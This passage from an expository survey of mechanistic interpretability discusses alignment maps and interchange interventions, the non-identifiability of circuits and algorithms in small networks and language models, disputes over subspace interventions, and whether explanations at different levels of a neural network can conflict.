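The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and the task of naming the indirect object. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order "A and B ... A gave it to" or "A and B ... B gave it to". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with smaller models that had failed to learn the task, and gave perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the largest map gave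 nearly perfect IIA on it from the start of training.

The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. A perfect score is still possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in each of those the map can push the activations toward the answer that the algorithm predicts. Without a swap, an untrained model still gets the task wrong, so the algorithm fails to predict its output. Researchers can catch this error by reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to the IIA, as Sutter and colleagues do. This check cannot distinguish between two algorithms that both give the right answers.

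### Should the maps be linear?

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which cannot contain an arbitrary code book. The best evidence for it comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues had trained to use a known algorithm. The task is to look at three pairs of objects and answer yes if pairs 1 and 2 both match or pairs 2 and 3 both match. One algorithm checks these two conditions, then whether either holds. Another checks whether pair 2 matches and whether at least one of pairs 1 and 3 matches, then whether both conditions hold. The two algorithms always give the same answer, just as 2 × 5 + 3 × 5 equals (2 + 3) × 5, but their intermediate results differ.

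They trained one network to keep the intermediate results of the "either" algorithm in its second layer, and another to do the same for the "both" algorithm. The table gives the IIA in that layer.

| Network trained to use | Alignment map | IIA of "either" | IIA of "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" | Linear | Perfect | About 0.75 |
| "Either" | Non-linear | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| "Both" | Linear | About 0.65 | Perfect |
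| "Both" | Non-linear | Perfect | Perfect |

Linear maps picked out the right algorithm each time, and non-linear maps could not tell the two apart.

Linear maps also distinguish our two circuits. We treat D1 and D2 as numbers and have the shortcut circuit answer yes if D2 is above one half. After a swap under a linear map, the new D2 is a weighted sum of D1 and D2 from both the base run and the donor run, with the same weights for every swap. For a base run whose first pair matches, the two-comparison algorithm predicts that the answer will not change if the donor's first pair also matches, so raising the base run's D2 from 0 to 1 has to turn a no into a yes. If the donor's first pair differs, the algorithm predicts the opposite answer, so the same change has to turn a yes into a no. A fixed weight on the base run's D2 cannot do both, so no linear map makes the two-comparison algorithm fit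 the shortcut circuit.

Linear maps are preferable for more than convenience, because each neuron begins by computing a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. One step is therefore enough for a neuron to extract a variable that lies along a direction. If a variable is available only through a complicated function, the network would need several more layers to use it.

But networks do not always store information along directions. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols, and found that the direction of the activations gave the symbol while their order of magnitude gave its position. Suppose a symbol A adds 100 to the value along a certain line if it comes first, 10 if it comes second and 1 if it comes third. The value is 1 if A is only third, 100 if it is only first and 101 if it is both. The last digit shows whether the third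 symbol is A. A weighted sum with a cutoff cannot recover this, because the answers for 1, 100 and 101 are yes, no and yes. A researcher who allowed only linear maps might wrongly conclude that the network does not store the third symbol. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody has yet found a variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model.

Linear maps can also be too permissive. The 45-degree rotation of the equality network was linear, and it let a description pass that leaves the first comparison unused. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports a similar problem with trained maps, some of which link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a map could let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations failed to find meaningful representations in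 the paper's harder tasks, and adding a more general linear step made such false pathways more likely. The paper still recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail, with careful checks for false pathways.

Sun and Toneva's definition of a representation restricts the maps further, requiring linear maps in both directions that cannot magnify their input. A limit like this would stop a map from magnifying differences as tiny as those that remained between first objects in the pairs network. But it assumes that only large differences matter to the network's computation, and a later layer with large weights could use small ones.

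We could instead allow maps of any complexity but count that complexity against the explanation. The rotation for the network with inputs p and q takes one number to describe, an angle of 20 degrees. The code book takes 12 entries, and with 1,000 inputs it would take 999,000. Researchers who trained probes to read information from activations had the same problem, because a complicated probe can learn a task by itself. Some controlled for how much a probe could memorize, and others measured accuracy against complexity or looked for the shortest description. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved, and they see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. They intuitively favor linear maps, partly because the linear scores followed Pythia's accuracy during training, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher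 than the model's own accuracy.

### Trying the map on new inputs

A map that works like a code book has no entry for an input its maker did not consider, which suggests training the map on some inputs and testing it on others. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalization should play a crucial part, because the maps in their proof are extremely overfitted.

Whether a non-linear map works on an untrained model can depend on how much the test inputs differ from those used to train the map. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, and the non-linear map still worked on untrained models. When the test sentences used entirely different names, the map failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained version, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This test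 distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, even with non-linear maps allowed.

It is less clear that the test can be used to choose between algorithms. The experiment with new names fitted one algorithm to two models, but the triviality problem is about several algorithms that fit one model. In the networks with a known algorithm, non-linear maps scored almost perfectly for the wrong algorithm on fresh swaps of the same kind as those in training. A harder change of inputs might have exposed the error, but none was tried on those networks. The test also can't be applied to a network with only four possible inputs, because there are no new inputs to try.

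### Cheap implementation, demanding explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion more readily. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm if any reversible translation, however strange, makes the algorithm fit. They value causal descriptions because we can use them to control a system and to work out what would happen if things were different, and even a strange translation lets us do this. They read the proof as a recipe for controlling a network through whichever algorithm we choose. They compare it to results in which a system's success at a task implies something about its insides, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

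They add that even if a system does implement an algorithm, saying so may explain very little. We usually want to know what the system will do with inputs we have not tried, after more training, or on a task we can only loosely define, rather than only how it handles a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. We would expect her to manage pairs of arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. We would have no reason to expect this if that description fit her only through a strange translation.

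They therefore ask for translations that are native to how a system works, in which new inputs reach the right variable without the researcher's help. As evidence that this is achievable, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to find an algorithm's variables inside a model. Finding these variables helped them predict whether the model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. One task, for example, asked whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered versions gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The models tended to be right when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used.

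This reply usefully turns a question about definitions into one that experiments can answer. A translation that fits the training swaps but predicts nothing about Turkish lira is a poor explanation. But the point about control seems weak. In the code book, we worked out which answer the algorithm predicted and then forced the network into a state that gives that answer. Someone who can force a layer into any state can already get any answer without the algorithm. The reply also doesn't define "native". Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction on translations to vary between kinds of system and kinds of task, so researchers would have to find it case by case.

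### What is left of faithfulness to an algorithm

If we allow every reversible map, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between behavioral and explanatory faithfulness disappears for any network that meets the five assumptions. Any algorithm that gives the right outputs then also passes every test of its steps, so calling it faithful at the algorithmic level only means that its outputs are correct. A failed test would only mean that the researcher had not yet found the right map, so no one could show that such an algorithm is unfaithful.

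The theorem covers only the case in which any map is allowed, so it does not make all algorithmic explanations equally good. It does show that the claim "this network follows this algorithm" is incomplete unless the researcher also says which maps she allowed and which inputs she tested them on. A high score with a simple map on unfamiliar inputs is good evidence for the algorithm, but a low score may only mean that the network stores the variables in a form the map cannot capture.

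Choosing which maps to allow also means making an assumption about the network's features. A researcher who allows only rotations assumes that the network stores each variable along directions in activation space, and she may misjudge the algorithm if that is wrong. A psychologist can often study an algorithm without knowing much about neurons. This is harder with a trained network, because the evidence for an algorithm is only as good as the evidence about how the network represents the algorithm's variables.

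Lower-level facts can also answer questions that the scores can't. In the shortcut circuit, the connections show that nothing in the circuit uses D1. The circuit itself therefore doesn't reach its answer by the two-comparison algorithm, even though the relabeling passes every swap.

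## Rival explanations at the same level

Relabeling the shortcut circuit to fit the two-comparison algorithm required a very flexible alignment map. But several explanations can pass the same tests even when they use simple maps and describe the network in the same units.

Two explanations compete when they use the same units but give different accounts of what happens inside the network. Explanations can also differ without competing. For example, "The network compares the two pairs" and "h1 and h2 hold the result of the first comparison" are both true of the equality network, and the second adds detail that the first leaves out.

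In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three co-authors call two explanations incompatible if they share an explanatory goal and a simplification strategy but describe different computations. The goal is the behavior to explain, and the strategy is the kind of simpler description a researcher looks for and how she tests it. Incompatible explanations may propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels simplify the network in different ways, so this definition does not count them as incompatible.

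They asked whether the usual tests pick out exactly one explanation. This property is called identifiability, a term from statistics. If we can observe only the sum of two numbers, and it is always 10, we can't determine from any amount of data whether the numbers are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6.

### Two circuits that each suffice

The XOR of two inputs, a and b, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. We can build a network that computes it twice:

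- h1 = max(0, a − b) and h2 = max(0, b − a)
- h3 = a + b and h4 = max(0, a + b − 1)
- y = ½ × (h1 + h2) + ½ × (h3 − 2 × h4)

The network answers 1 if y is greater than ¼, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y from h1 and h2 alone | y from h3 and h4 alone | y in the full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
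| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete h3 and h4, the remaining circuit still answers every input correctly by comparing the inputs. If we delete h1 and h2 instead, the remaining circuit is also always correct, but it counts the ones. A common test of a circuit is its error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. Both circuits have zero error and two units, so we can't use error or size to choose between them.

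### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and had learned XOR. They searched it in two ways, each corresponding to a common research strategy.

In the circuit-first search, the researchers listed the network's possible circuits and ran each one with every other neuron and connection removed. They kept the circuits that made no errors, then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, working from the first layer to the last. A gate fits if some cutoff divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match the gate's outputs. When several gates fitted a neuron, the researchers followed each possibility separately.

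The algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR built from logic gates. It assigned the formula's intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons and measured the IIA of each placement. It then kept the placements with perfect IIA and removed redundant ones. The paper calls the remaining placements minimal.

The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with no errors. Each could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas but found 159 perfect minimal placements, with some for each formula. Neither result depends on the unrestricted maps in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. The circuit-first search, for example, allowed only a cutoff on each neuron's activation.

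They then trained many more networks on simple logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

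Many of the counts are lower bounds. In the larger set of experiments, the circuit-first search considered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network's components, because there were too many others to test. The number of readings grows exponentially with the size of a circuit, so the larger, untested circuits could have had far more readings. The search also ignored gates spread over several neurons. In the first example, the algorithm-first search tried two formulas, although 56 formulas of the permitted depth compute XOR.

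Harder training did not narrow the explanations to one. When the researchers trained networks of width three to compute several gates at once, both counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, plausibly because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare parts. Beyond four gates, the counts did not change significantly. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of error-free circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

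They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. They could not search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its narrow final part. If the earlier part has any valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209, because that circuit can be joined to each of the ones they found. This is only weak evidence about large networks, because the part they searched was as small as their other examples.

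### Trivial variants

Some of these thousands of explanations hardly differ. The appendix of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* lists all 24 readings of one XOR circuit, and the first two differ only in the output neuron. The layer before it has two neurons, P and Q. One reading treats the output as "not P", and the other treats it as "Q and not P". These give different results only if P and Q are both 0, which never happens, because in both readings P is 0 only when the circuit's inputs differ and Q is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

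An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. If we run the network on the input 1, 1 but give P its value from the input 0, 1, both neurons are 0. The answer should then be 1 if the network computes "not P" and 0 if it computes "Q and not P", so the result would rule out one of the readings. The circuit-first search did not use interchange interventions.

Other readings are coarse versions of the same detailed account. In half of the 24 readings, one first-layer neuron computes "not both inputs are 1", and in the other half it computes "neither input is 1". Both fit because the neuron's activation has three ranges. It is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are. A cutoff of −0.003 separates the lowest range from the other two, which gives the first reading, and a cutoff of 0.321 separates the highest, which gives the second. The neuron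 tracks how many inputs are 1, and the readings conflict only because the search required every variable to have two values.

The algorithm-first search also counted some algorithms twice. For the same network, four of the 56 formulas had perfect placements, 12 placements in all. Two of these formulas, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same rule, and their placements use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas are a similar pair, so the four formulas represent only two algorithms.

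The raw counts therefore exaggerate how many different explanations fit a network, and nobody has recounted them without the trivial variants. Genuine rivals would remain, though. For example, comparing two inputs and counting how many of them are 1 are different computations in separate neurons, and either passes the usual test of circuit error as the whole explanation.

### Asking more of an explanation

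That test removes the units outside a circuit. A stricter test keeps those units but gives them the values they have on another input. In the XOR network we built, suppose the inputs are 0, 0 but h3 and h4 have the values they take on 0, 1. Then y is ½ and the network's answer is 1. The comparison circuit predicts 0, since h1 and h2 have not changed. The counting circuit fails in the same way if we swap h1 and h2 instead. Only an explanation that includes both routes predicts the results of both swaps.

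The same group of researchers put this idea in general terms in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They define an interpretability task by three choices:

- μ, a distribution of questions about the network, including questions about interventions
- E, the set of explanations that the researcher allows
- D, a measure of the error between two answers to a question.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error,

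L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk. In the XOR example, suppose E contains the two circuits and the description with both routes. If μ covers only the four ordinary inputs, all three explanations have a risk of 0. If we add the two swaps and weight all six questions equally, each circuit gets one question wrong and has a risk of 1/6. Only the description with both routes still has a risk of 0, so the task becomes identifiable.

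If some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends more targeted interventions for networks like this one, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behavior. If many explanations fit the data because E is too broad, the remedy is to restrict E, for example to simple explanations.

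Some rival explanations might fit the results of every possible intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. It is less clear whether this could happen with a neural network in practice, because we can intervene on any part of it. For example, the two readings that differed only when P and Q were both 0 looked equivalent until we considered a swap.

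A separate danger is finding an explanation where there is nothing to explain. The salmon in the title comes from a study in 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods found brain areas that seemed to respond, because the analysis had not corrected for the large number of tests. The corresponding check for a neural network is to apply the same method to copies with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

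p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, none of which scores as high, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one experiment, simple probes could tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Testing against random networks can rule out an explanation that would fit almost any network, but it can't distinguish the comparison circuit from the counting circuit, because both would pass.

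### Unstable circuits in language models

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, so they repeat a search with different data or settings and measure how much the result changes. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have ten connections each and share six, their index is 6/14, or about 0.43.

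In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. When they repeatedly resampled the prompts used to find a circuit, the average index was 0.56. Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. On a task that involves naming a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings produced a circuit with an index of only 0.086 relative to the most typical circuit. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

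Instability does not prove that several explanations are equally good. As Méloux and colleagues point out, some of it may come from small samples or from the approximations that make a search feasible, and better methods could reduce instability from either source. Non-identifiability would persist even with unlimited data, so certificates like those of He and colleagues could not remove it.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters to find out whether different circuits also work differently. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers used four groups of words, ranging from rare to common, plus a mixture, and ran each search three times.

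The models appear to copy rare and common words in the same way, although the circuits for the two kinds of words had different connections. Connections found for only one group of words improved performance on other groups' words 81 to 97 percent as much as on that group's words. Repeated searches seldom found the same group-specific connections. Swapping internal activations between groups also supported the conclusion that the computation was the same. The same tests did detect the difference in small models trained to use two different rules.

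Makou and colleagues present this as evidence that non-identifiability extends beyond toy networks. The evidence supports that claim if an explanation is a list of connections, because many lists work about equally well. But the circuits seem to carry out one computation, so the result does not show that the models have rival algorithms. The result also depends on which connections the test keeps. A looser test, which keeps all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection in the circuit, raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

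*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined how GPT-2 small names the indirect object of a sentence. Mahale varied seven choices in the search for a circuit, using only options from published software, and 7,561 combinations of settings produced one. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of short statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The most common statement (41 percent) attributed the behavior to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28 percent) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers.

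Mahale also checked whether the circuits answered the same prompts correctly. He used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from the circuits' accuracy alone. Kappa was 0.015, so he rejected the idea that the circuits are one mechanism described in different words.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the smallest circuits averaged only 51 percent accuracy, and two circuits that fail on half of the prompts are poor explanations rather than rival good ones. For the largest circuits, which were about 95 percent accurate, a low kappa means only that their few errors fall on different prompts. The circuits that Makou and colleagues compared all recovered at least 80 percent of the original model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task. Its more robust finding is that analysts using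 defensible settings can contradict each other. Even when he compared circuits of the same size and recorded only whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers, 27 percent of pairs disagreed.

### Two aims in a dispute over subspaces

Researchers can also disagree about whether an explanation that passes its tests explains the network at all. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that an intervention on a subspace (a direction or group of directions in activation space) can activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but doesn't in ordinary runs. The intervention then changes the output as predicted, but the explanation misrepresents how the network normally works.

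A network with one input, x, and three hidden units shows how this can happen. The first unit, u, equals x but is not connected to the output. The second, d, is 0 for every input. The third, s, equals x. The output is s + 2 × d, so in ordinary runs the network passes x to the output through s.

Suppose a researcher claims that the network stores x in the sum u + d. She tests this with a swap along a direction in activation space, taking u + d from the donor run and keeping u − d from the base run. The table shows the results when x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the donor run.

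| What we take from the donor run | u, d, s | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| s | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| u + d | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Both u and d | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |

Swapping u + d gives the donor's output for any pair of inputs, so the claim has perfect IIA, as does the rival claim that x is in s. The problem with the first claim is that taking all of u and d from the donor run has no effect (last row), so the network cannot be using the information about x that they hold. Swapping the sum works only because it sets d to 2, a value that never occurs in ordinary runs.

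Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended distributed alignment search, which learns the subspaces to swap, in a 2024 reply. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, one of their arguments was that the method's explanations still allow researchers to predict and manipulate a network's behavior. In the small network, a researcher can make the output 5 by setting u + d to 5. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda wanted to know which mechanism the network ordinarily uses, and the claim about u + d is wrong for that purpose.

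Méloux and his co-authors consider the debate resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation. This settles whether a method can be useful, but it does not make the claim about u + d faithful, because d is always 0 and the output never depends on u. The claim can also lead to wrong predictions. Someone who took it for the whole explanation would expect the output to stay the same if s were set to 0, but on x = 1 the output falls from 1 to 0.

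## Whether explanations at different levels can conflict

The rival claims about u + d and s place the same information in different parts of one network, so at most one describes how the network normally works. A circuit and an algorithm are harder to compare because they describe the network in different units. Méloux and his co-authors do not count such explanations as incompatible. But when a circuit and an algorithm seem to disagree, a researcher still needs to know whether one of them must be wrong.

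### An argument from the definitions

The definitions of an intervention and an exact transformation are enough to show that two exact abstractions of a network cannot contradict each other about the same run. The argument does not rest on any experiment:

1. Take an intervention on the network that both abstractions cover. When we run the network with it in place, every unit gets one value. Call this complete state s.
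2. The first abstraction is exact, so if we translate the intervention and run the abstraction, we get the translation of s into its variables.
3. The second abstraction is also exact, so the same procedure gives the translation of s into its own variables.
4. Both results are true of s, and two true statements about one state cannot contradict each other.

For example, suppose we run the equality network on 0, 0, 1, 1 but replace h1 and h2 with their values from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0. In terms of activations, h1 is 1 and y is 0.01. In the two-comparison algorithm, the first pair differs, the second matches, and the answer is no. In the one-step description, the answer is no. These descriptions differ in detail, but all are true of this run.

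Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar point about a single abstraction. They note that an exact transformation preserves statements about what happens and about what would happen under an intervention. Pîslar and colleagues call the two models linked by such a transformation compatible representations of the same phenomena. The argument above extends this to two abstractions through the state they share.

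Explanations at different levels are guaranteed to be consistent only if both abstractions are exact and we compare them on the same run under the same intervention. Any conflict must come from an inexact abstraction or from comparing different runs or interventions.

### Where conflicts come from

Descriptions of trained networks are rarely exact, and two approximate descriptions can contradict each other. Suppose a larger equality network compares objects numbered 0 to 9 correctly, except that it mistakes 4 and 5 for the same object. A researcher proposes an algorithm that compares both pairs perfectly. She also finds a circuit, but it leaves out a unit that the network needs to tell 8 from 9.

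| Input | Network | Algorithm | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 7, 7 | no | no | no |
| 4, 5, 7, 7 | yes | no | yes |
| 8, 9, 7, 7 | no | no | yes |

The algorithm gives the network's answer on all but 392 of the 10,000 possible inputs, and the circuit also fails on 392. But they disagree on 768 inputs. On each of these inputs one of them is wrong, and we can find out which by running the network.

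Two descriptions can also conflict about untested inputs. If the researcher had tested only objects numbered 0 to 3, the algorithm and the circuit would both have been exact on all 256 inputs but would still have made different predictions about the input 4, 5, 7, 7. The compatibility argument does not cover this case, because the tests would have established exactness only for the smaller range.

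Some explanations at different levels only seem to conflict, because they describe different interventions. In the shortcut circuit, for example, the answer seems not to depend on the first comparison if we set D1, but it does if we set the relabeled B1, which also gives D2 a new rule. The two statements are consistent once each specifies its intervention.

Finally, explanations can conflict when one of them claims that a network uses one algorithm and no other. The two-comparison algorithm and the one-step description are both exact for the equality network, so the network uses the first, but not only the first. Pîslar and colleagues point out that every task has infinitely many algorithms, because we can always add useless steps. A successful test of one algorithm therefore doesn't show that it is the only one, and anyone who claims that it is has to specify which other algorithms and alignment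 maps they have ruled out.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Two partly accurate algorithms may conflict because each describes the network on a different set of inputs. Pîslar and colleagues explored this possibility in the GPT-2 small model they had trained to add three numbers. They asked whether an algorithm that predicted 70 percent of swaps correctly would be mostly right or completely misleading about the network.

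A small example shows how both algorithms could be partly right. Suppose X, Y and Z are each 1 or 2, and a network stores an intermediate sum in P. If X is 1, it stores X + Y and then adds Z. If X is 2, it stores Y + Z and then adds X. The table shows what happens when we replace P with its value from another run.

| Input | Donor | P from donor | Network's output | "X + Y first" | "Y + Z first" |
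|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Each algorithm has an IIA of 62.5 percent over all 64 combinations of input and donor. If we use "X + Y first" only for inputs with X = 1, and "Y + Z first" only for inputs with X = 2, each algorithm correctly predicts every swap when the input and donor both come from that algorithm's inputs.

A combined model formalizes this idea by dividing the inputs into groups and assigning an algorithm to each group. In the researchers' illustration, the numbers range from 1 to 10, and a network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, Y and Z first if X is 4, 5 or 6, and all three at once if X is larger. The last group is assigned the trivial model, which has no intermediate sum. The researchers define the *strength* of a combined model as the share of inputs that are not assigned the trivial model.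 Since 400 of the 1,000 inputs have X above 6, the strength is 60 percent. Assigning the trivial model to every input would guarantee a perfect IIA but reduce the strength to zero.

To form the groups, the researchers swap values between every pair of inputs in both directions and test each algorithm on the results. A pair scores 1 if the algorithm predicts both results, 0.5 if it predicts one, and 0 if it predicts neither. For each algorithm, they then build the largest group they can find whose average score stays above a chosen threshold, starting with the inputs that succeed with the most others. They keep the algorithm with the largest group and repeat the search on the remaining inputs. In an example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, one algorithm covers five inputs with an average score of 0.45. A second algorithm cannot explain any swaps among the other three, so the strength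 is 62 percent.

At layer 7 of the addition model, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.9, but not when it was 0.8.

They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". One method works out the part in brackets and then applies the outer "not". Another first rewrites the expression as "X or not Y". If X and Y are both true, both methods give the answer true, but the first computes "not X", which is false, as an intermediate step, while the second uses X, which is true.

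At layer 10, when a perfect IIA was required, single descriptions of different stages of these methods covered at most half of the inputs. Some combinations of descriptions covered 75 percent, and one covered 88 percent (56 of 64 inputs). That combination describes the inner operator next to X as still separate on some inputs, and both the inner and outer operators as already applied to X on others. When the required IIA was lowered to 0.8, all single and combined descriptions covered every input.

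These results show that a single algorithm can fail on many inputs because it describes only one stage of a computation that the network has completed for some inputs and not for others. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the researchers chose the groups to give high scores on the same swaps they used to calculate those scores. In the small example, we know that the value of X separates the groups, but the search returns only a list of inputs, which we cannot use to predict how the network would treat a new one. The scores also leave out swaps between groups. These make up half of the 64 swaps in the small example, and the combined model does not predict a number for any of them.

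### An explanation already inside the network

If two explanations conflict, we need to know what would make one of them right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that the network itself contains an implicit explanation, the ur-explanation, for researchers to find. They start from the fact that networks generalize, meaning they do well on new inputs. To do so, a network must have learned regularities in its training data, which come from regularities in the world. For example, the position of an ideal pendulum follows a short equation, so anyone with the equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a long list of observations. The ur-explanation does not depend on what a researcher believes, so her explanation can be right or wrong about it.

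They place faithfulness at the algorithmic level because the lowest level is too easy to match. A complete record of the network's arithmetic on one input is always available and is a formal proof of the network's output on that input, but it is not concise or illuminating. They want an explanation that someone could turn into a working program, with stages that match the network's layers.

To argue that researchers can recognize such an explanation, they adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that it would be a miracle if scientific theories made accurate new predictions while being far from the truth. Similarly, they argue, a network's success on new inputs would be a miracle if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. They extend this reasoning to explanations of networks, concluding that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation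 if it predicts the activations at every layer and interventions show that the network uses those activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that each network has a single ur-explanation. The main problem is that the no-miracles argument supports only the claim that a successful explanation is approximately true, and several approximately true explanations can be successful at once, as the two-comparison and one-step descriptions are. An explanation can also predict well and still be wrong about the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a faithful explanation is the clock account by Nanda and colleagues, but the clock formula also fits the scores of a pizza network fairly well, and later researchers have questioned whether trained networks use the clock. However, predicting scores is an easier test than predicting every layer.

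Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, proposes criteria for choosing between rival explanations, such as simplicity and success on new data. It starts from the two accounts of networks that combine permutations, which seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard these qualities as signs of truth. They can give us reason to prefer one explanation without showing that another is false.

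They also require an explanation to closely match the activations at each layer, but leave open what counts as a close match. They accept that the best explanation depends on a researcher's concepts and purposes, and they agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. For example, if an explanation gives an activation of 2 and the true value is 2.04, it is accurate to within 0.1 but not to within 0.01. They add that the researcher has to choose how to measure precision.

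They could reply that a researcher's purposes determine how closely she needs to approximate the ur-explanation, but not what the ur-explanation is. This is reasonable, and it preserves the idea that explanations can be wrong. But matching layers is still a problem. The equality network has two hidden layers, while the two-comparison algorithm has only one intermediate stage, so it gives no values for k1 to k4. We could add a step to fill the gap, but then the circuit's layout would determine how many steps the algorithm has.

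### Choosing a level for prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that the right level depends on what someone wants from an explanation, above all accurate predictions about new inputs. They prefer simple, general algorithms not only for convenience but also because a system that has to generalize from limited examples benefits from finding a short rule. They cite evidence that both people and neural networks favor compressed solutions. A short algorithm is therefore a reasonable guess about what a network has learned.

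They also ask whether a simpler, slightly inaccurate algorithm can explain a network better than an exact one. The network that confuses 4 and 5 is an example. We could make its algorithm exact by adding a rule that 4 and 5 count as the same. Strictly speaking, the network implements this algorithm, not the one that compares perfectly. But under the exact algorithm, the network makes no mistake, because it correctly follows an odd rule. With the simpler algorithm, we can say that the network misrepresents 4 and 5 as the same object, which explains its wrong answer on 4, 5, 7, 7.

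Two possible reasons have been suggested for preferring the simpler algorithm. If the network is part of a larger system that treats its answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simpler algorithm may describe an ideal that the network is moving toward. Looking for simpler algorithms may also lead to better predictions in general. We could test the first idea by training the network further and checking whether it learns to separate 4 from 5.

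The objection to this position is that an explanation could be useful without matching the network. The simpler algorithm gives the wrong answer on 4, 5, 7, 7, whatever we use it for. The claim about u + d helped a researcher control the output but was wrong about ordinary runs. So judging that an explanation is better is different from judging that it is more faithful. It seems better to use our aims in explaining to choose between faithful descriptions, or to decide which errors we can tolerate, than to define faithfulness by them.

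### Mechanisms within mechanisms

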